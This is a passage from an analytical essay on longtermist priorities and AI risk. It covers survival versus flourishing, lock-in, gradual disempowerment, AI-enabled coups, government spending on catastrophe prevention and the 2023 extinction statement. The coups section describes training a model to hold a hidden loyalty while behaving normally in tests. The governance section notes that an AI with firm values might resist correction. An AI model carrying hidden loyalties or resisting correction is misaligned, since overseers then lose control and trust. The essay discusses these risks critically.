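How much is at stake in these moderate losses? In an earlier series of essays, partly written with the researcher Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the value of surviving with the value of what he calls flourishing. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model behind the comparison:

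expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without an event that permanently leaves the future with almost no value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI systems that create nothing worthwhile. F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such an event. On the scale for F, extinction is 0 and a "best feasible future", which is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, is 1. The model treats the chance of surviving later centuries as a constant that nobody can affect today. If risk continues in those centuries, as Thorstad worries, the gains from survival and from flourishing would therefore shrink by the same proportion.

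MacAskill illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If people eliminated the risk to survival, it would be worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If they left that risk unchanged but ensured that any surviving civilisation reached a best feasible future, it would be worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

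| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Forethought considers the first, third and fourth rows a reasonable range, and thinks that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival. The last row represents the view that almost any civilisation that survives will do nearly as well as possible. On that view, survival is more than twice as large a problem as flourishing. Flourishing has more room for improvement than survival whenever S is higher than F, so the argument should not persuade people who expect AI to kill everyone.

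Estimates of F are much less certain than estimates of S. A low F doesn't mean life will be miserable. MacAskill thinks a society free of today's obvious faults, with plenty of everything people now want, could still fall far short of the best feasible future. He may be right, but his view depends on how much better a future can get as it grows larger and stranger, a question the argument about a ceiling on goodness left open. Someone whose idea of a good future is the hundred billion happy people on a restored Earth has little reason to accept an F of 0.1.

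Forethought also argues that saving the world is worth less than it seems, because worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%, as before. But if people learn that their efforts prevented a catastrophe, the chance that they live in the badly run world rises to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. The expected value of the future they saved is then only 1.9% of the best feasible one, about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed. The effect is real, but its size here depends entirely on the invented figures. Forethought acknowledges a counterargument, that more efficient algorithms might make AI both more dangerous and able to create more value.

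These ratios compare the results of fully solving each problem, which nobody knows how to do, so they don't measure how much good anyone can do. A cure for ageing would be worth vastly more than a cure for hay fever, but a health minister couldn't infer from that which research will succeed.

### How a temporary advantage could become permanent

Work on flourishing makes sense only if its effects last. A sceptic can argue that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade, as those of empires and ideologies have so far. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument would support a narrower rule instead of Maxipok, one requiring only that some civilisation descended from humans survives. A society of machines that had replaced humanity would satisfy that rule, so work to stop AI systems from taking over, which existential risk researchers usually rank near the top, would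 lose much of its priority.

They also think the sceptic is wrong about the coming century, and consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction. Human institutions drift because officials die and their successors have different ideas. But a government could write a constitution and have AI systems enforce it. The systems could keep their goals the same by storing copies of themselves in many places and checking working versions against the originals. If they also controlled the police and the army, nobody might be able to amend the constitution, even if everyone alive wanted to.

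The division of space could also cause lock-in. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, for example by surrounding it with dust or threatening to destroy what the attacker wants. The first group to arrive could then keep its territory, laws and values indefinitely.

Earlier and more ordinary events could decide who benefits. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for only ten years but uses that time to find ways to hold on for another twenty, during which his scientists develop AGI. A coup that would once have mattered for a decade could therefore affect the whole future.

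A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that even machines would stay the same. An AI system has to keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change its plans, or even the meaning of the concepts its makers used to express its goals. It can also be rational for a system to act randomly at times, which would give a locked-in society occasional chances to escape. These are good reasons to doubt that lock-in would last for billions of years, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would last for a few thousand, which would still be far longer than any government has lasted.

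*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a more damaging objection. It accepts that events this century could have lasting effects, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good or bad on average. If a future ruler is as likely to be kind as cruel, making his rule permanent prolongs the result but does not make it better or worse on average. Supporters therefore need cases where they know which outcome is better. The strongest are those in which most people lose their say over the future, and two works from 2025 describe how that could happen.

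### Losing control slowly

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their starting point is that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. AI could weaken that dependence one step at a time:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and any company that refuses loses business to its competitors.
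2. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. AI systems also take over administration and security, so officials need less cooperation from citizens.
4. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and more of their company. Ideas can then spread because they suit the systems that pass them on, even if they are bad for people.
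5. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and the new laws speed up automation.

No machine needs to rebel or deceive anyone. People might see what was happening and still be unable to stop it, because they would no longer be able to use strikes, taxes and votes to put pressure on those in power.

The obvious remedy is to tax the new wealth and share it, but this needs a government that still answers to its citizens. Voters would therefore have to secure their share while they still had the power to insist on it. In a discussion of MacAskill's work, a commenter called Simon first suggested that competitive markets and taxes on harmful side effects might be enough for a good future. Ord replied that markets alone guarantee only that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, which can be true even when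 one person has everything and eight billion live in misery. Simon agreed and added redistribution to his proposal.

### Seizing power with the help of AI

The faster route requires someone who wants power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that a coup has always needed many helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse orders. Once AI systems can do these jobs, a small group no longer needs to persuade so many people.

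A head of state could take the most direct path to seizing power with AI. He could put AI systems into the armed forces and government offices, perhaps in response to a real foreign threat, and have them built to obey him personally instead of the law or a chain of command with several people in it. If he then ignored an election or a court, there would be too few human soldiers left to stop him.

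The leaders of an AI company could act more secretly by training a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. They might then use it to help train its successors, which could inherit the hidden loyalty. By the time the army and the ministries use these models, that loyalty could be very hard to detect. A company or government with a large lead could also keep its best systems to itself, giving it the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and propagandists that no rival could match.

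Nobody has carried out the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as possible, but their account identifies things an inspector could check, such as who can change a military model's instructions, whether outside experts have looked for hidden loyalties, and how many people have access to a company's strongest system. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to inspect, because every step may be legal and profitable.

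Either route could end in an existential catastrophe, which would lower S, if the loss of control were permanent and the future nearly worthless. A ruling group that treated people tolerably but permanently closed off better possibilities would lower F instead. Someone trying to prevent a coup doesn't need to know which outcome would follow, and this is the main practical reason not to treat survival and flourishing as rival causes.

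### The questions added for governance

Concern for the quality of the future adds at least four questions to those about extinction, the most urgent of which is how to keep power divided. Forethought notes that many people work against autocracy in general but very few work on the risk of military coups that use AI. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill discusses why a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

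People must also decide what character to give AI systems. A system that always accepts correction is safe only if the person correcting it has good intentions, since it would also help the leader of a coup. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to have good values of its own and to be able to reflect on them. The danger is that a system with firm values might resist people who were right to correct it.

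Nobody knows whether digital minds could be conscious, but if they could, the policy on how to treat them might affect more beings than any other. Denying them protection could lock in suffering on an enormous scale, but giving them full political rights could quickly put them in control, because software is easy to copy and they might soon outnumber humans. How to weigh these dangers depends on facts about consciousness that nobody knows yet, so it seems wise to avoid permanent laws in either direction.

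Rules for space may also be pressing, although they sound the least urgent of the four. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, according to notes for a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord*. The episode considers whether the US could use that lead to shut its rivals out of space. One guest, Avi Parrack, expects the US to build the capability but not use it.

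MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people can approach these questions either by trying to make lasting decisions better or by postponing them. A temporary ban on claiming territory beyond Earth would postpone a decision, as would treaties that expire unless governments renew them. An advantage of postponing is that governments don't need to agree on what an ideal society looks like.

### Viatopia, and who gets to decide

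MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a halfway stage. A society that reached it would be well placed to go on to one of the best possible futures. MacAskill doesn't claim to know what that future would look like, and a society in viatopia might not know yet either. He compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where travellers may not know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

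MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but most of their designs from earlier centuries now look horrible. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which MacAskill thinks would not be enough if AI produced many huge problems at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia would need includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and open debate in which better arguments tend to win. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible.

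MacAskill's (2026) forum post *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On his illustrative figures, the world today scores 8%. The definition makes clear how ambitious the goal is, but nobody could use it to tell whether a country had reached that goal.

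Readers of the forum post asked who would decide. David Mathers saw no reason to think that people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. He also noted that the essay didn't mention concentrations of wealth and power, although MacAskill has stressed that danger elsewhere. Wei Dai argued that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. He thinks this would require a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. Tristan Katz objected to offering any positive vision of such a dangerous change, and thought the priority should be delaying superintelligence until people can make it safe.

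Wei Dai's objection is the most serious, because the list is less neutral than it appears. People who believe that their religion or party already has the truth will not want to keep every future open. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them. This is a strong practical argument for concentrating on survival. It applies less to the more modest parts of MacAskill's programme, because rivals who disagree about everything else may still want to stop any one of them from gaining permanent control.

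### Whether the work can succeed, and whether it can wait

Forethought writes that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Using the earlier figures, with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, removing 1% of the risk to survival adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. To match that, work on flourishing would have to raise F from 10% to 10.025%. That is a small increase, but nobody can tell whether a law on digital minds has raised F by that much or lowered it.

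Improving the long-run future may also be harder than securing survival. Most people badly want to stay alive, so campaigners against extinction can appeal to a wish people already have. Far fewer care whether distant galaxies are put to good use, and some will oppose changes that take away their money or power. An AI company or a foundation can fund safety research alone, but rules on space or on AI systems' rights usually need governments to agree. New fields also take years to produce results, and superintelligence may arrive first. Forethought accepts that work on the long-run future looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

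Forethought's main reply is that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about a hundred. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves another 10% of an ordinary problem. Solving 10% of a problem ten times harder would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Forethought thinks few problems are that hard unless they are impossible in principle or nobody has a plan for solving them. It also guesses that survival receives 10 to 100 times as much good work as flourishing, so the easiest gains in flourishing may still be available. The reply is reasonable for problems where people can recognise progress, but weaker for questions like the rights of digital minds, where they may not know which changes would be improvements.

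The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, reports in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that the series "pretty dramatically" changed his mind about the best thing to do. MacAskill is more cautious. He claims only that flourishing and survival are roughly comparable priorities, and his main reason for not making a stronger claim is concern about tractability.

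A final objection is that survival comes first in time. No one can improve the future if humanity goes extinct, and people who survive the next few decades may have superintelligent advisers to help with the remaining problems. Forethought concedes that this can greatly reduce the value of starting early, perhaps by 90% for some problems. The objection is convincing for questions about how to govern distant star systems, where early work may prove irrelevant and better advice is likely to come. It is much less convincing for coups and for the values of the first very capable AI systems. Those problems will arise at the same time as the danger of extinction, in the same companies and ministries, and whoever gains control then will also decide how the superintelligent advisers are used.

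## The case for acting on AI catastrophe without appeal to the far future

The arguments for survival and for flourishing both imply that governments should spend money on behalf of people who may never be born. Governments may not need that reason to act, because an AI disaster that caused human extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive now. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that the methods officials already use to judge road safety and pollution rules justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to longtermism.

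### The price of a small risk

Those methods require a monetary value for reducing the risk of death. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk slightly, or by observing how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

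As an illustration, take a country of 340 million people and a policy that lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000:

340,000,000 × 0.0001 × $10,000,000 = $340 billion

The policy prevents 34,000 deaths on average, so it is worth up to $340 billion. Nobody born later enters the calculation.

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 5% for nuclear war, 3% for pandemics and 10% for AI, they put the combined risk over the next hundred years at at least 17%. That would give an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

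They estimate that a package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in five steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
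3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

Shulman and Thornley chose a low value of life and a high discount rate to make the test hard to pass. They think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely. If the reduction is that large, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

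Their weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the package would be worth only $323 billion on the harsh assumptions and would fail the test. With a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it would be worth about $805 billion and would still pass.

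AI also accounts for very little of the package. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for pandemic defences and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. But $10 billion is a small sum for a government, and even on the harsh assumptions the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

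### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

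In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk that comes from spending 1% more. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

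The full model allows for diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
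| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mainly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

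These shares are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but in the baseline it lowers the risk of death only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000. The model, at least in the March 2025 draft, appears to include ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk but only one year as a cost. If all ten years are counted as a cost, the best share in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8% of GDP. His argument for heavy spending therefore seems sound if the risk is several per cent, but not at the 1% he uses.

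Jones also expects much less from spending than Shulman and Thornley do. They estimate that $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while his baseline implies a reduction of only about 0.005 points. Their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and leaving out the far future makes that matter more, because there is no astronomical number of future lives to outweigh a mistake.

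### When a risk is too small to bother with

A government that can't estimate the odds of a danger still has to decide whether to look into it. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) holds in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity.

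Price uses the rule against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He objects to where the editorial puts the burden of proof, and takes no position on how likely the doomsday is. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. People who want to set the threat aside therefore need much stronger evidence than people who want to examine it. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had such evidence, especially when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell were worried.

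One could object that the rule, like other arguments from tiny probabilities, seems to forbid almost anything. Price considers this objection reasonable, but answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts to tell serious warnings from silly ones. He adds that the objection has little force for AI, because worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

This is a good answer when deciding whether to investigate, but it is less helpful when deciding whether to build advanced AI at all. A limit of one in ten million would rule out building it on almost any expert's estimate of the risk. Abandoning the technology could also lead to a great many deaths, and Price's rule gives no reason to ignore those either.

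### What people alive today could lose by waiting

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. As an invented example, suppose that AI would make everyone ten times richer overnight, and that a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, as implied by valuing a life at $10 million spread over 40 years. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, people should accept a risk of up to 34%. If extra income loses its value as fast as Jones assumes in his work on spending, the limit is 17%, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 18%.

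Longer lives make a much larger difference. If AI also doubled the years people had left, the 17% limit would rise to 58%. Jones likewise found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* shows that the case for taking such risks weakens if people can pause to work on safety, or if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives much further. He considers only people who already exist, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and it might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old,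 giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody immediately, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, but about one person in 40 would die in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. A year's delay improves the chance of a successful launch by about two percentage points. It also costs about two points, because some of those who would have benefited die first. Bostrom's best delay in this case is therefore only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year of waiting gains about five points and costs little more than one,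 so a longer delay is worthwhile. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among many others:

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

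The results depend heavily on how much people value years that are centuries away. If safety never improves, immediate launch is best under the table's assumptions even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. If future years are discounted by 3% a year, never launching becomes best at a risk of 50% or more. People who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.

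In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers will probably learn most about safety once they can study the actual AI system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes or by creating an oppressive system to enforce it.

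In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to both Bostrom's assumptions and his omissions. He argues that many people care about future generations, and that few would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom includes a version of his analysis in which extra years gradually lose their value, and this lengthens the delays only modestly. But that version leaves out what people want for their descendants. Häggström's most important complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

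In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to support speeding up AI, even though the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. In a reply, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that nobody should use the delays in the table as a timetable.

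### Where future people change the answer

The largest disagreement is about how fast to proceed. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to cut the risk by one percentage point. On the assumptions of his 2026 paper, the same cut justifies a delay of about five months when the risk is already low. The difference arises almost entirely because the later paper leaves out people who don't yet exist.

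Discounting the future can have a similar effect to leaving future people out. Growiec and Prettner explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, so no finite gain in income could make up for losing it. With discounting, faster growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later.

Counting future people makes less difference to spending on safety. Shulman and Thornley accept that a government committed to strong longtermism would spend more than cost-benefit analysis supports. It would also move money from nuclear war towards AI and pandemics, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. But they expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the best measures would already be funded and the rest would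 partly duplicate them. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

Refuges are an exception because a well-stocked bunker would save few of the people alive today, though it might allow survivors to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley suggest basing spending on refuges on how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, as US agencies have done when valuing access for disabled people. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually.

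Their reasoning is convincing for safety research while governments spend so little on it. It doesn't extend to slowing AI down, because each year of delay does great harm to people alive now. It also largely ignores the quality of the future. A calculation based on deaths prevented would leave out a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody, although living people would have strong reasons to fear it.

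### Should campaigners stop talking about the far future?

In a 2022 debate on the EA Forum, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda proposed that effective altruists simplify their message by focusing on existential risk. He argued that anyone who sees at least a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance of one from engineered pandemics, has enough reason to act. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that longtermism rarely leads to different practical conclusions from careful thought about the next hundred years.

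Alexander had to invent a case in which counting future people would change the decision. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that such choices often arise in practice.

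The reply is that reasoning only about the present undervalues extinction, even when it supports the same policies, as Parfit's two nuclear wars illustrate. People who aren't longtermists may agree because they feel they owe something to earlier generations, as Ord argues in *The Precipice*. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Campaigners who never mention the future therefore give up an argument that many people find persuasive once they consider it.

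The best message also depends on the audience. An official who must show that a regulation is worth its cost can use the value of a statistical life, but that figure is unlikely to inspire many voters. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should make their moral case openly, so that citizens become willing to pay more for the future. They also want longtermists to commit not to press governments, in public or in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise people may reasonably fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice the present generation. This commitment is easy to accept for safety research, which present people have good reason to fund anyway, but much harder for someone who believes that a long delay to AI would protect humanity's whole future and that most voters would prefer not to wait.

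## The 2023 extinction statement and the objection that it distracts

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known public warning about AI, a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. People who disagreed about how much future generations matter could all sign it, whether they were longtermists concerned about the distant future or parents concerned about their children. Critics replied almost at once that such warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting.

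### How the statement came about

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. He testified to Canadian MPs that he was already worried about extinction when he entered the field, and had hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons not to be. Instead, he found that hardly anyone was thinking about it, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Six weeks before the statement appeared, Krueger (2023) described in *Facing AI extinction* how the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth. Krueger asked why more experts were not speaking up.

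The Center for AI Safety wanted its *Statement on AI Risk* to make the subject respectable. According to its preamble, the statement aims to help people voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" that many experts share that concern. A belief is common knowledge only if the people who hold it also know that others do. A hundred researchers may all be worried, but each will keep quiet if she thinks she is the only one, and a public list of names shows her that she isn't.

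The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta signed. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the center's director, counts more than 500 academics and industry leaders among the signatories. People from well outside the field also signed, including a former president of Estonia and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, asked McKibben why he had risked taking attention from the climate. McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time.

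Politicians noticed the statement. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported the following week that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had shared it and said his government was looking at the issue "very carefully". One signatory, commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the post that announced it online, called it the most important statement on AI risk to date and reported showing it to almost every audience of officials and business leaders. That is a supporter's impression, and nobody can say how much politicians would have done without the statement, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

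### Why it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the comparison in the press release. Countries had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and he thought AI called for the same level of effort. The public had paid little attention to pandemics before Covid-19, and governments could avoid repeating that mistake with AI by setting up institutions before they needed them.

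The statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority but gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sign it alongside someone who puts it at one in five. It also leaves out how or when AI might kill everyone, who would be responsible and what anyone should do about it. Hendrycks told *Fortune* that a longer statement can obscure the main point and that people might object to small details. He hoped that others would work out the policies.

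The statement's brevity won more signatures but made them harder to interpret. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but two days after publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He explained that he had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war and deserved as much effort as future pandemics receive, which he called "a really low bar", and that the headlines about extinction surprised him. Nobody knows how many others read it his way. The list is therefore good evidence that hundreds of prominent people wanted governments to take severe AI risks more seriously, but weaker evidence of how many thought extinction was a real possibility.

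An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had made a much more definite request in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He then signed the May statement, which asked nothing of his company. Meyer suspected that the statement appealed to executives because they could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has treated extinction as a priority, as they could have checked whether it had paused for six months.

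### The claim that attention is limited

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which Price criticised, put the distraction hypothesis in its headline. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also wanted the planned British summit on AI to include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities most exposed to them. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted this proposal in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) and complained that the editorial had dismissed the larger risk without engaging with it.

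Others had made the same complaint before the statement. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* called the focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects now. One of its examples was the water used to cool data centres, which it put at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre.

The distraction objection is most convincing where total attention is fixed. If a parliamentary committee has six days for hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has two left for fraud, hiring software and everything else. A summit with a hundred seats has the same limit. Newspapers and voters are less predictable. A front-page story about extinction may replace one about football or taxes, and may make some readers curious about AI's other effects. Attention is scarce, but supporters of the objection still have to show that extinction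 receives attention that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

### The claim that warnings serve the companies

The linguist Emily Bender responded to the May statement by urging people to worry about the harm companies are doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in *Scientific American* that August and in a book, *The AI Con* (2025). They hold that talk of existential risk is hype that makes AI products sound powerful and leads regulators to focus on imaginary dangers.

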